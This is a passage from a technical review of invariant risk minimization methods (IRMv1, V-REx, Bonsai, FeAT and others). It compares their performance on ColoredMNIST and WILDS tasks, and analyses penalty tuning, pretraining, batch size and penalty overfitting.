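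Zhang and colleagues tried five penalty weights for each method, or five values of the equivalent setting. For IRMv1, V-REx, IGA, Fishr and CLOvE, these ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. The other settings closely followed the original experiment. They then chose the weight and the stopping epoch using test accuracy, which gave every method the best possible chance of doing well.

All nine methods still failed from random initialization, at all five weights. Pretraining helped, but the best length differed between methods and followed no consistent pattern. Too much pretraining could lower the result by more than 20%. For six of the methods, Zhang and colleagues also report the best accuracy with and without pretraining:

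| Test accuracy (%) | Random start | After ERM pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 ± 2.4 | 68.9 ± 1.1 |
| V-REx | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 69.3 ± 0.7 |
| Fishr | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
| Spectral Decoupling | 49.8 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 1.1 |
| CLOvE | 43.9 ± 4.2 | 63.7 ± 2.5 |
| IGA | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 50.7 ± 4.2 |

The oracle reached 72.1%. Selecting runs by test accuracy makes the failures in the left column more convincing, since even the best of many runs was close to chance. But it makes the successes in the right column look better than a practitioner could expect, because the selection for pretrained networks also covered five pretraining lengths. ERM pretraining does not always help, since IGA did not benefit from it at all.

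Zhang and colleagues plotted three penalties (IRMv1, V-REx and Spectral Decoupling) for a two-bit problem with squared loss to see why the length of pretraining matters so unpredictably. Invariant bits were wrong 10% of the time in both environments, and spurious bits were wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. Pretraining moves the network towards the ERM solution and away from the zero output, where all three penalties are low. But the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often climbs before it descends, or runs along the bottom of a long, narrow valley. Two networks that leave ERM training at slightly different points can therefore end up in different places.

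Both short and long pretraining can also fail for a simpler reason. After very few steps, the network may still be close to zero, or may not yet have learned the shape of the digits. After many steps, it may rely so heavily on colour that the penalty has to undo a lot of training.

### Drift from the correct solution

The penalties are also too weak to keep a network at the correct solution, since networks that Zhang and colleagues started there still drifted towards relying on colour. The penalty weight in that test was 1,000 for Spectral Decoupling and 100,000 for the other five methods in the published plot. The plot leaves out Fish, which failed to learn the task, and RSC and LfF, whose accuracy dropped too fast, so the six methods it shows are the more stable ones.

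A penalty can be too strong in one place and too weak in another because IRMv1 and V-REx are built from squared terms. Their gradients are large where the environments disagree and vanish where they agree. Raising λ scales the gradient, but the gradient is zero at the invariant rule, so the penalty opposes the training loss only after that loss has moved the network towards using colour.

The worked example shows how far it should move. Let δ be the change in the shape logit from its value at the invariant rule, and let $b$ be the colour logit. For small changes, the IRMv1 penalty averaged over the two environments is approximately

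$$P\approx\tfrac12\left[(0.206\,\delta-0.218\,b)^2+(0.206\,\delta-0.163\,b)^2\right].$$

If the network raises only the colour logit, both terms grow. If it also raises the shape logit by about 0.92 for every unit of colour, the terms nearly cancel and only $0.00074\,b^2$ remains. The penalty therefore has a narrow valley, like those in the two-bit plots, and curves about 200 times more sharply across the valley than along it. A network that becomes more confident about shape and colour together can rely somewhat on colour with little increase in the penalty.

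Along the valley, the gradients of the training loss and the penalty balance at a colour logit of about $177/\lambda$, roughly twice the value for V-REx. The logit is 0.018 at λ = 10,000 and 0.0018 at λ = 100,000, so in this idealized problem a large weight would hold the network almost exactly in place.

Real networks drift further, so the flatness of the penalty cannot fully explain the drift. The size of Adam's steps may also contribute. At a learning rate of 0.0005, Adam typically moves each weight by up to about 0.0005 per step. If all 390 weights in the last layer moved in the direction that raises the logit, and the hidden units had values near 1, the logit would change by about 0.2 in one step. This is roughly 100 times the colour logit that the balance allows at λ = 100,000, so Adam's steps could repeatedly push the network out of the valley. V-REx stayed in place under plain stochastic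 gradient descent, which fits this explanation, but IRMv1 and IGA still drifted, so there must be other causes too.

Drift makes the stopping time another setting to tune. A run can reach a good solution and then drift away from it, in which case its final accuracy is a poor indicator of its best accuracy.

### Batch size

Most IRM experiments on ColoredMNIST use every training image in each update. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes training worse. An update computed from all the data has no sampling noise, and some noise can help an optimizer leave a poor local minimum.

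They compared the full batch of 50,000 with batches of about 1,000 for seven methods: IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr, IRMv0, IRM-Game, BIRM and SparseIRM. IRMv0 penalizes the gradient with respect to the whole classifier. IRM-Game trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages their predictions. BIRM and SparseIRM are a Bayesian and a sparse version of IRM designed for large networks.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues tested every network in 19 environments, in which colour disagreed with the label at rates from 0.05 to 0.95. The table gives the average accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst environments. A perfectly invariant network would have a gap of zero.

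| Method | Accuracy, full batch (%) | Accuracy, small batch (%) | Gap, full batch (points) | Gap, small batch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13 | 68.33 | 3.43 | 2.04 |
| IRMv0 | 65.39 | 68.37 | 4.69 | 1.32 |
| IRM-Game | 65.69 | 67.73 | 8.75 | 1.67 |
| V-REx | 67.42 | 68.42 | 3.76 | 1.65 |
| BIRM | 67.93 | 68.71 | 3.81 | 1.35 |
| SparseIRM | 67.72 | 68.81 | 3.65 | 1.72 |
| Fishr | 67.88 | 68.69 | 4.37 | 2.13 |
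| Average | 67.02 | 68.44 | 4.64 | 1.70 |

The average accuracy rises by only 1.4 points, but the gap shrinks by almost two thirds. The difference between the best and worst methods also falls, from 2.5 points with the full batch to 1.1 with small batches. Some of the published differences between penalties may therefore come from how people trained the models. Three techniques designed to improve large-batch training helped less than small batches did. The best of them, which favors weights where the loss stays low under small changes, reached an average accuracy of 67.63%.

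However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size, because longer training or better tuning could account for some of the gain. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues kept the inherited settings for the full batch, with 190 epochs before the switch and 500 in total. For the small batches, they retuned the settings to 50 epochs before the switch and 200 in total. With batches of 1,024, an epoch has about 49 updates, so the small-batch networks received about 9,800 updates and the full-batch networks 500. Both used a penalty weight of 1,000,000, which the paper describes as the original setting, although it is 11 times the value in the original code.

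Small batches also have a side effect on the penalty itself. Suppose $g$ is the true gradient that IRMv1 squares in one environment, and $\hat g$ is its estimate from $n$ examples. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2]=g^2+\frac{v}{n},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the gradient between individual examples. Squaring the estimate therefore adds a positive amount even when the network is perfectly invariant. At the invariant rule of the worked example, $v$ is 0.226. With 512 examples per environment and λ = 10,000, the extra term adds 4.4 to an objective whose training loss is 0.56. With 25,000 examples per environment, it adds 0.09.

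This extra term disappears when all outputs are zero, so it pushes the network towards the constant predictor. V-REx has the same problem, though half as large, because two estimated risks differ by chance even when the true risks are equal. For IRMv1, the unbiased estimate from two halves of the batch avoids the problem. Without that estimate, a smaller batch will probably need a smaller λ.

### Tuning the weight and the starting time together

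The best weight depends on how far pretraining has gone, so fixing one and then tuning the other is risky. Searching over both is practical because all the runs can share their pretraining.

On natural data, noise limits what such a search can find. Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 0.5 to 1,000 on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, and found that test accuracy after ERM pretraining varied chaotically with the weight. For IRMv1, the standard deviation across five seeds was 6.8 points when they chose settings on held-out data from the training hospitals. The difference between two five-run averages then has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between two weights could easily be chance. Accuracy varied much more smoothly with the weight when they trained only the classifier on a frozen representation with a richer set of features.

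A reasonable procedure, given this evidence, is as follows:

1. Run ERM once for each of three or more random seeds, and save the network at three or four points, for example after 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the planned number of updates. Each saved network is a possible starting point for the penalty.
2. Find the scale of λ. On held-out data from the training environments, measure the loss $L$ and the penalty $P$ of a fully trained ERM network, and compute $(L_0-L)/P$, where $L_0$ is the loss of the best constant predictor. Above this value, even the constant predictor has a lower objective than the ERM network, and so does any invariant rule that predicts better than a constant. In the worked example, it is $(0.693-0.354)/0.0033$, or about 100.
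3. Try that weight and 10, 100 and 1,000 times that weight from every saved network. Divide the objective by λ, start a new optimizer at a lower learning rate, and give every run the same number of updates after the switch.
4. Log the unscaled training loss, the penalty and the size of the logits. Discard settings that regularly collapse, and save networks throughout the penalized phase in case they drift.
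5. Average over the seeds and choose a combination whose neighbours in the grid also do well. An isolated peak is probably luck. If the best weight is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
6. If the batch size changes, repeat the search over λ, and compare batch sizes at an equal number of updates.

With four starting points, four weights and three seeds, this takes 48 penalized runs but only three pretraining runs. Step 5 needs a validation score, which should come from an environment used for neither training nor the final test.

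## Why features learned first decide the result, and how to pretrain for more of them

Every run in the search just described starts from a network already trained with ERM, which limits what the penalty can do. If the representation is frozen, the penalty can only change how the classifier weighs existing features. Even if the featurizer can change, the penalty gives little help in finding a new feature, because it depends only on the network's outputs, which a feature the network has not learned does not affect.

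### What ERM learns, and how fast

In their 2023 paper on feature learning, Chen and colleagues analysed this in a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has two patches. The first contains the two-bit model, with the invariant bit (shape, in ColoredMNIST) along one direction and the spurious bit (colour) along a perpendicular one. The second is random noise. The network has one set of filters for each class, and its output is the average response of one set minus that of the other. Training changes only the filters, so two numbers describe what the network has learned: how far the filters have moved in the shape direction, $\gamma_{\text{inv}}$, and in the colour direction, $\gamma_{\text{spu}}$.

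The main theorem on ERM assumes a linear activation, so the network computes a linear function of its input. It also assumes small initial weights, little noise, enough data and features that are right more than half the time. Each training step then changes the shape feature by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_{e}\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i}\frac{s_i}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

where $n_e$ is the number of examples in environment $e$, $m_i$ is the margin on example $i$, and $s_i$ is +1 if the shape bit matches the label and −1 if it does not. The colour feature follows the same formula with the colour bit in place of the shape bit.

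At the start of training, all margins are close to zero, so every example has a weight of about one half. Each feature then grows in proportion to the fraction of examples where it predicts the label correctly minus the fraction where it doesn't. On the original ColoredMNIST, that difference is 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour. Chen and colleagues prove that when the spurious feature is the better predictor, it grows more than the invariant feature at every step, but that both features grow and converge.

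With ColoredMNIST's flip rates, the final logits are 1.73 for colour and $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ for shape, the same as in the worked example's ERM solution. The shape logit equals that of the invariant rule, so in this model ERM learns shape as well as it should, and its only mistake is that it also uses colour.

The weight $1/(1+e^{m_i})$ in the formula shrinks as the network becomes confident about an example, so a feature learned early leaves less gradient for the others. Researchers call this gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues designed Spectral Decoupling in 2020 to counter it. In the worked example, if colour reached its final logit before the network had learned any shape, the network would start learning shape at 51% of the normal initial rate. If colour predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, that rate would be 4%.

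A related idea is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on features that are easy to compute even when harder ones are also useful. The model by Chen and colleagues leaves this out, since both of its features are single directions of equal length. With ColoredMNIST's flip rates, its colour logit therefore stays between 1.4 and about 1.6 times its shape logit throughout training, so the linear network never learns colour well while barely learning shape. A real network can do so, because it needs many pixels to compute shape but only a few to compute colour.

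Chen and colleagues also sketch an extension to nonlinear activations. It uses an earlier result that wide two-layer networks behave like linear models early in training, so it covers only that phase.

### What IRMv1 does with the features it finds

Chen and colleagues prove three results about IRMv1, one for each kind of starting point.

The theorem for a random start allows smooth nonlinear activations and any number of environments. If the initial weights are small and λ is large enough, the scalar gradients that IRMv1 squares become as small as desired while both features stay close to zero. The required λ is $1/(\sigma_0|\mathcal{E}|^{3/2})$, where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of training environments. With $\sigma_0=0.01$ and two environments, this is about 35, far below the penalty weights normally used on ColoredMNIST.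 The theorem describes the network when the penalty has become small and does not rule out that it learns features later, but the barrier around the zero output usually prevents this.

Starting from a converged ERM solution, one step of IRMv1 strengthens shape and weakens colour if the activation is linear and the flip rates are those of the original ColoredMNIST. The same happens in the worked example. At the ERM solution, the network is underconfident in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and overconfident in the one where it is right 80% of the time. The penalty's gradient lowers the colour logit by 1.9 units for every unit it adds to the shape logit.

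Under the same restrictions, if the network starts with colour but almost no shape, one step of IRMv1 makes the shape feature even weaker. Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalty cannot recover an invariant feature that the network has not learned well in pretraining.

The third result probably needs a further condition, because it fits a network whose pretraining ended early better than one that has learned colour fully. In the worked example, with a shape logit near zero, the penalty pushes shape down only while the colour logit is below about 1.56. Up to roughly that point, the network is mostly underconfident, and adding a little shape would justify even more confidence, so it raises the penalty. At a colour logit of 1.73, where colour alone would converge, the network is overconfident in one environment. Adding shape reduces that error by more than it increases the error in the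 other environment, so the penalty pushes shape up.

The second and third results also concern a single step, and they don't establish where training ends up. On ColoredMNIST, too much pretraining lowers the final accuracy, although the two results, taken at face value, suggest that longer pretraining is always better. Chen and colleagues stopped ERM after 150 epochs on the original dataset because longer training made performance much worse, and their visualizations suggest that ERM can lose features it had already learned.

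### Bonsai

If a penalty mostly selects among existing features, pretraining should supply as many useful ones as possible. Zhang and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called Rich Feature Construction, or Bonsai. It trains several networks, each under conditions that make the earlier networks' features insufficient, and then combines them:

1. Merge the training environments and train a network with ERM. Stop when it begins to overfit a validation set.
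2. Divide the training examples into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong.
3. Train a new network from random weights with worst-group training, which computes the average loss on each group at every step and reduces the largest one. Stop when this network begins to overfit.
4. Divide the whole training set again according to the new network's answers, and add these two groups to the earlier ones. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a chosen number of rounds.
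5. Combine the networks by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the predictions of others. The combined network has a single featurizer and one linear classifier for each round. Its loss averages separately over the examples that every round classified correctly and over the rest, so a large number of easy examples cannot drown out the hard ones.
6. Keep the featurizer, start a new classifier from the average of the linear ones, and train with ERM or an invariance penalty. The featurizer can be frozen or not.

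ColoredMNIST illustrates why step 3 leads to a new feature. The ERM network's predictions follow colour, so step 2 separates the images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour does not. A rule that uses only colour is always right on one group and always wrong on the other. Its lowest possible worst-group loss is 0.693, which it reaches by outputting zero. A rule that uses only shape is right on 75% of the images in each group, so its loss is 0.562 in both. In the idealized problem, worst-group training therefore learns the invariant rule without a penalty or environment labels.

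Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let $C_i(\Phi,w)$ be the loss on group $i$ with featurizer $\Phi$ and linear classifier $w$, and let $\Phi_k$ be the features found so far. Compare

$$\min_{w}\max_i C_i(\Phi_k,w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\Phi,\,w}\max_i C_i(\Phi,w).$$

If the second value is lower than the first, the new featurizer contains something useful that $\Phi_k$ lacks. In the example above, the values are 0.693 and 0.562.

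But the second-round network is not always the one to keep. When shape is the better predictor, the first round mostly finds shape and the second finds colour. Zhang and colleagues showed this problem with PI, a method that relies on the second-easiest feature. PI reached 70.9% on the original ColoredMNIST, but on a version where shape predicts better than colour it reached only 51.0%, compared with 80.3% for IRMv1 with a frozen Bonsai representation. Distillation keeps the features from all rounds, so the choice among them can wait until the penalty is applied.

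### Results from different starting points

On the original ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 reached 54.0% test accuracy from a random start. The table gives test accuracies for the other starting points Zhang and colleagues tried, with two discovery rounds for Bonsai.

| Test accuracy (%) | ERM start | Bonsai start | Frozen Bonsai |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |
| V-REx | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 69.9 ± 0.4 |
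| Fishr | 69.2 ± 0.9 | 70.2 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 0.8 |
| Spectral Decoupling | 65.5 ± 1.1 | 69.8 ± 0.6 | 70.4 ± 0.4 |
| CLOvE | 63.7 ± 2.5 | 67.1 ± 3.8 | 68.4 ± 0.8 |
| IGA | 50.7 ± 4.2 | 69.4 ± 0.7 | 70.0 ± 0.8 |
| No penalty (ERM) | 27.3 ± 0.4 | 43.4 ± 2.8 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |

For IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, ERM pretraining of a well-chosen length worked almost as well as Bonsai. IRMv1 did worse with Bonsai than with ERM pretraining when the featurizer could still change. Bonsai helped more with methods that had done poorly after ERM pretraining, especially IGA. With a frozen Bonsai representation, all six methods finished within two points of each other, which suggests that much of the earlier difference between them came from the optimization rather than the penalties.

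The comparison also favours the ERM start, since those results come from the best of five pretraining lengths, chosen by test accuracy.

Freezing the featurizer limits the drift towards colour because the network can no longer learn new colour features. The classifier can still put more weight on the existing ones.

The pattern is different on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task. The accuracies below are averages over five runs, with settings chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals.

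| Starting point | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | V-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM pretraining for the penalties) | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 69.1 ± 8.1 |
| Frozen ERM features | – | 69.6 ± 10.5 | 69.6 ± 10.5 |
| Two Bonsai rounds | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 71.6 ± 4.2 | 73.4 ± 3.3 |
| Two Bonsai rounds, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 77.9 ± 2.7 |
| Three Bonsai rounds, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 72.7 ± 5.5 | 72.7 ± 5.4 |

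Two frozen rounds raised plain ERM by almost 12 points and reduced the spread between runs to about a quarter of its original size. A third round lost nearly half of the gain, possibly because it found weaker features, which distillation then had to fit into a representation of the same size. The individual networks reached 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% in the first, second and third rounds. The number of rounds is therefore another setting to choose.

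Distillation can also fail. With a weight decay of 0.01, the distilled network reproduced only 93.9% of the earlier networks' training predictions, and plain ERM on its frozen features reached 75.2% with a spread of 7.8 points. With a weight decay of 0.000001, it reproduced 99.7%, which led to the 78.2% in the table. Zhang and colleagues kept the decay this low whenever later training could change the featurizer, because a stronger decay destroyed the representation. Checking how well the distilled network reproduces the earlier networks' predictions can reveal this problem before any penalty is tuned on top of it.

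### FeAT

Bonsai trains a complete network in each round and combines the networks only at the end. Chen and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and provides no way to tell during training whether a new round has helped. Their alternative, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), keeps one featurizer throughout and adds a new classifier in each round.

After each round, FeAT divides the training data according to the current classifier's answers. The examples it got wrong form an augmentation set $D^a$, which presumably needs features the network has not learned. The examples it got right form a retention set $D^r$. In round $k$, the loss is

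$$\max_{i}\ \ell_{D_i^a}(w_k\circ\varphi)\;+\;\lambda_r\sum_{i}\ell_{D_i^r}(w_i\circ\varphi),$$

where $\varphi$ is the featurizer, $w_k$ is the new classifier and $w_i$ is the classifier from an earlier round. The whole training set counts as the first augmentation set. The first term is worst-group training, as in Bonsai. The second tests whether the old classifiers still work on the changing featurizer, so it rises if the featurizer loses what they relied on. The retention weight $\lambda_r$ is separate from the penalty weight λ, and was 0.01 on ColoredMNIST. At the end, FeAT averages all the classifiers.

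The full version stops when a new classifier's training accuracy falls below a threshold, which indicates that no useful feature remains. The experiments use a lighter version that keeps only the latest sets and the previous classifier. On ColoredMNIST, this lighter version stops when training accuracy and retention accuracy add up to less than 130%. Retention accuracy is the network's accuracy on the examples it had already learned.

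| Dataset and round | Training accuracy (%) | Retention accuracy (%) | Sum | Test accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, round 1 | 85.1 | – | – | 11.1 |
| Original, round 2 | 71.9 | 88.1 | 160.0 | 70.6 |
| Original, round 3 | 84.9 | 43.8 | 128.8 | 10.1 |
| Label noise 0.1, round 1 | 88.6 | – | – | 73.5 |
| Label noise 0.1, round 2 | 74.3 | 85.9 | 160.2 | 17.3 |
| Label noise 0.1, round 3 | 86.1 | 48.1 | 134.1 | 85.4 |
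| Label noise 0.1, round 4 | 77.3 | 29.1 | 106.4 | 12.5 |

On the original dataset, the third round undoes the gain from the second, and the rule correctly rejects that round, but by a narrow margin. It scores 128.8 against a threshold of 130, while the useful third round on the other dataset scores 134.1. A threshold of 135 would have rejected both rounds, and one of 128 would have accepted both. The method gives no reason to expect that 130 would suit a new dataset.

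Test accuracy also alternates between high and low, probably because the lighter version keeps only the latest split. Once a classifier uses shape, colour is again the best way to correct its errors, so the next classifier uses colour.

Chen and colleagues then trained with invariance penalties on frozen representations from ERM, Bonsai and FeAT. They also ran the usual procedure, in which the featurizer can still change after ERM pretraining.

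| Test accuracy (%) | ERM, not frozen | Frozen ERM | Frozen Bonsai | Frozen FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, original | 67.29 | 59.81 | 70.28 | 70.57 |
| V-REx, original | 68.62 | 65.96 | 70.31 | 70.82 |
| No penalty, original | 17.14 | 12.40 | 11.21 | 17.27 |
| IRMv1, label noise 0.1 | 76.89 | 73.84 | 76.71 | 82.33 |
| V-REx, label noise 0.1 | 83.52 | 81.20 | 82.61 | 84.70 |
| No penalty, label noise 0.1 | 73.06 | 73.75 | 70.95 | 76.05 |

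On the original dataset, Bonsai and FeAT differ by 0.3 points with IRMv1, well within the spread of 0.7 between runs. FeAT's clearest advantage is with IRMv1 on the second dataset. FeAT does not help every method. IGA did better with Bonsai on the original dataset (70.2% against 67.1%), and CLOvE gained nothing from FeAT on the second.

### Do the gains carry over to natural data?

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on six WILDS tasks. Besides Camelyon17, the tasks were detecting toxic comments (CivilComments), recognizing land use in satellite images (FMoW), identifying animals in camera-trap photographs (iWildCam), predicting star ratings from reviews (Amazon) and identifying genetic treatments from cell images (RxRx1). Each task has its own measure, such as accuracy for the worst demographic group in CivilComments, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

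| Task | ERM start, no penalty | ERM start, IRMv1 | Bonsai, no penalty | Bonsai, IRMv1 | FeAT, no penalty | FeAT, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.5 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | 33.6 | 33.5 | 31.9 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| iWildCam | 28.2 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Amazon | 51.1 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
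| RxRx1 | 30.2 | 30.1 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 30.7 | 30.0 |

Without a penalty, Bonsai scored below ERM on four of the six tasks, including a six-point gap on RxRx1. With IRMv1, starting from Bonsai features gave lower scores than starting from ERM features on all six tasks, although several of these gaps were smaller than the spread between runs. FeAT avoided these losses, but its gains were under two points except on Camelyon17 and CivilComments.

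The 74.0% that Chen and colleagues got with Bonsai on Camelyon17 conflicts with the 78% that Zhang and colleagues reported. Training length may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained each discovery round for 10 epochs and the distillation for 20. An epoch has about 9,450 steps with batches of 32, and Chen and colleagues list only 10,000 steps in total for the two discovery rounds. But Chen and colleagues report that longer distillation caused overfitting in their runs, so more training might not have closed the gap. Their result is close to the 74.7% that Zhang and colleagues got from a Bonsai start without freezing when they also chose settings on a separate validation hospital.

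FeAT and Bonsai both take longer to train than ERM, but the relative increase is smaller on CivilComments than on Camelyon17. On Camelyon17, training took 56 minutes with ERM, 101 with FeAT and 215 with Bonsai. On CivilComments, it took 24 hours with ERM, 28 with FeAT and 58 with Bonsai.

### What the penalty adds to rich features

On Camelyon17, plain ERM did as well as IRMv1 and V-REx when trained on the frozen two-round Bonsai representation. The rise from 68.6% to 78.0% therefore came entirely from the representation, though it would have looked like evidence for the penalty to a practitioner who had tried only IRMv1.

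On CivilComments, the penalty and the richer features gave similar gains, and combining them helped only slightly more. IRMv1 alone raised the 55.5% baseline by 13.3 points, FeAT alone by 12.6, and the two together by 14.8. On the other WILDS tasks, adding IRMv1 to FeAT changed the result by at most 1.2 points in either direction.

ColoredMNIST is the clear exception. On frozen Bonsai features, Zhang and colleagues measured 35.6% for ERM and 69.9% for IRMv1. The representation contained shape, but colour still predicted the training labels better, so a classifier trained with ERM relied on colour. The penalty is useful when the network has already learned the right feature but another feature gives a lower training loss.

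Even there, the penalty mainly selects a solution that one of the discovery rounds had already found. On the original dataset, the second FeAT classifier scored 70.6% without a penalty, the same as IRMv1 on the finished FeAT representation. On the dataset with less label noise, the third classifier scored 85.4%, above both IRMv1 and V-REx. But the classifiers from the neighbouring rounds scored 17.3% and 12.5%, so it is hard to know which round to trust. A penalty uses the environments to make that choice without test data.

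An experiment that applies a penalty to a rich representation therefore also needs a plain ERM classifier trained on the same frozen features. Without it, readers cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of pretraining. This baseline takes little compute because only the last layer needs training.

### Are ordinary ERM features already good enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) dispute the assumption behind rich pretraining that ERM leaves out useful features. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, they argue that ERM usually learns adequate features and that the harder problem is choosing a good linear classifier on top of them.

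Their main experiment separates the two. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM on the training environments of several DomainBed datasets and froze its features. They then trained a new linear classifier on data from all environments, including the test environment, and measured its accuracy on other examples from the test environment. They call this "cheating" because data from the test environment are not normally available. If ERM had failed to learn the necessary features, no linear classifier could have compensated for their absence.

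The new classifier beat the best ordinary methods by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a full network trained with the same access to test data, though the gap was about 5 points in a few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues got much worse results when they repeated the test on the pretrained network before fine-tuning. ERM on the training environments had therefore added something useful, and the result was not just due to a large network containing some feature for every purpose.

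They also compared methods for training the linear classifier without test data. Averaging their results over the test environments of each dataset gives the following accuracies:

| Method on frozen ERM features | Office-Home (%) | DomainNet (%) | PACS (%) | VLCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 40.1 | 83.9 | 77.9 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 42.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 |
| ERM with environments weighted equally | 67.0 | 41.9 | 84.0 | 78.1 |
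| DARE | 69.2 | 42.4 | 84.9 | 77.7 |

IRM beats ERM on Office-Home and DomainNet, whereas with full-network training it was 5 to 10 points behind in some DomainNet environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty helps linear classifiers but is hard to optimize in deep networks. But the method in the third row matches IRM almost exactly without an invariance penalty. It only stops large environments from dominating the average. IRM also weights environments equally, because it sums their risks, and this could account for its whole advantage.

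Their method, DARE, transforms the frozen features of each environment to have zero mean and a common covariance. It then fits one linear classifier, constrained so that the environments' means do not affect its predictions. DARE keeps features that vary between environments, which IRM would discard, and it did best on three of the four datasets.

Zhang and colleagues replied with results on Camelyon17, where classifiers trained with penalties reached only about 70% on frozen ERM features, compared with 78% on frozen Bonsai features. They concluded that the ERM representation was not rich enough. That does not follow, because they trained the classifier only on the training hospitals, so it could have failed to use a feature that was present.

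Chen and colleagues tested this more directly on the same task, Camelyon17. Like Rosenfeld and colleagues, they trained a logistic regression on frozen features, using a random sample of the combined training and test data. It reached 95.1% with ERM features, 95.2% with Bonsai and 95.3% with FeAT, so the ERM features already contained nearly everything needed for the task. On CivilComments and FMoW, where the extra data came from a validation set instead, ERM features were within 1.6 points of the best alternative.

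Both sides are partly right because they measured different things. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured whether the features are present, and on these tasks they mostly are. Bonsai and FeAT appear to change how easily a classifier can find those features using training data alone. This fits the theorem on ERM, which predicts that the network learns the invariant feature but gives the spurious one more weight. On Camelyon17, the best result with FeAT features was 80.4%, from a worst-group method, and some data from the test hospital raised it to 95.3%. If even a small labelled sample from the new environment is available, retraining the last layer on it is likely to help more than any penalty or pretraining scheme discussed here.

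### Large pretrained models as the starting point

Most of these experiments used small networks or a ResNet-50. Many practitioners now start from much larger models such as CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, or DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. These models already provide the broad set of features that Bonsai and FeAT try to construct.

Features from large pretrained models leave little for other methods to improve on the standard benchmarks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers with ERM on PACS, where a model must recognize objects in one visual style after training on three others. Average accuracy rose from 95.0% with a small version of CLIP to 98.6% with a large one, and from 87.6% to 96.1% with small and large versions of DINOv2. The ResNet-50 features of Rosenfeld and colleagues had given 83.9%.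 The paper's own method, which gives the classifier information about the environment, helped less as the models grew, and hardly at all with the largest.

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar trend across several kinds of network. When a simple baseline on the pretrained features was already strong, other leading methods often only matched it or did worse. The paper's own method still beat the baseline by a clear margin, so there was room for improvement.

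*Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) provides stronger evidence that improvement is still possible. With one of the larger CLIP models, ERM averaged 74.3% over five benchmarks and the paper's method averaged 79.0%. However, that method merges models trained on different environments and does not use an invariance penalty.

High scores on these benchmarks may also overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that data collected from the web may already cover the styles in many of the tests. It fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and evaluated it on 33 datasets, and accuracy fell considerably on the datasets least like the training data. The paper also argues that making a large model's representation invariant can be harmful, because information about the environment may help the model generalize.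 It instead proposes strengthening that information in the representation and making only the final classification independent of it.

None of these experiments directly tests IRMv1 or V-REx on a large pretrained model whose fine-tuning data contain a strong spurious correlation. PACS mainly tests changes of style, and a model that already recognizes objects in every style has little need for a penalty. In a task like ColoredMNIST, relying on the wrong feature lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, and a richer representation alone did not prevent ERM from relying on it. For such a task, a sensible first experiment is to freeze the pretrained model and use its features to compare ERM, ERM with equally weighted environments, and the penalty.

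## How a large network drives the penalty to zero without becoming invariant

The calculations so far compute the penalty over each environment's whole distribution. In practice, training computes it from a finite set of examples, which a large network can memorize. The penalty is then close to zero even if the network relies entirely on colour for every new image. In this failure, called penalty overfitting, the penalty vanishes as it does in collapse, but the training loss is very low instead of high.

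### Why a perfect fit satisfies every penalty

Lin, Dong and colleagues, in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), proved this for the original two-level IRM problem. Let $\hat R^e$ be the average loss on the training examples from environment $e$, and suppose the network fits every example, so that $\hat R^e(w\circ\Phi)=0$ in each environment. The proof takes three steps:

1. The loss on an example is never negative, so no classifier can have a risk below zero.
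2. The network's classifier $w$ has a risk of zero in every environment, so it is optimal in every environment. That is exactly what the IRM constraint requires.
3. The sum of the risks is also zero, its lowest possible value, so the network solves the whole problem.

This argument holds whatever features $\Phi$ uses. A network can fit the training data perfectly by using shape and memorizing the mislabelled digits, or by using colour and memorizing the exceptions. Both networks are solutions, and the IRM objective does no more to distinguish between them than the ERM objective does.

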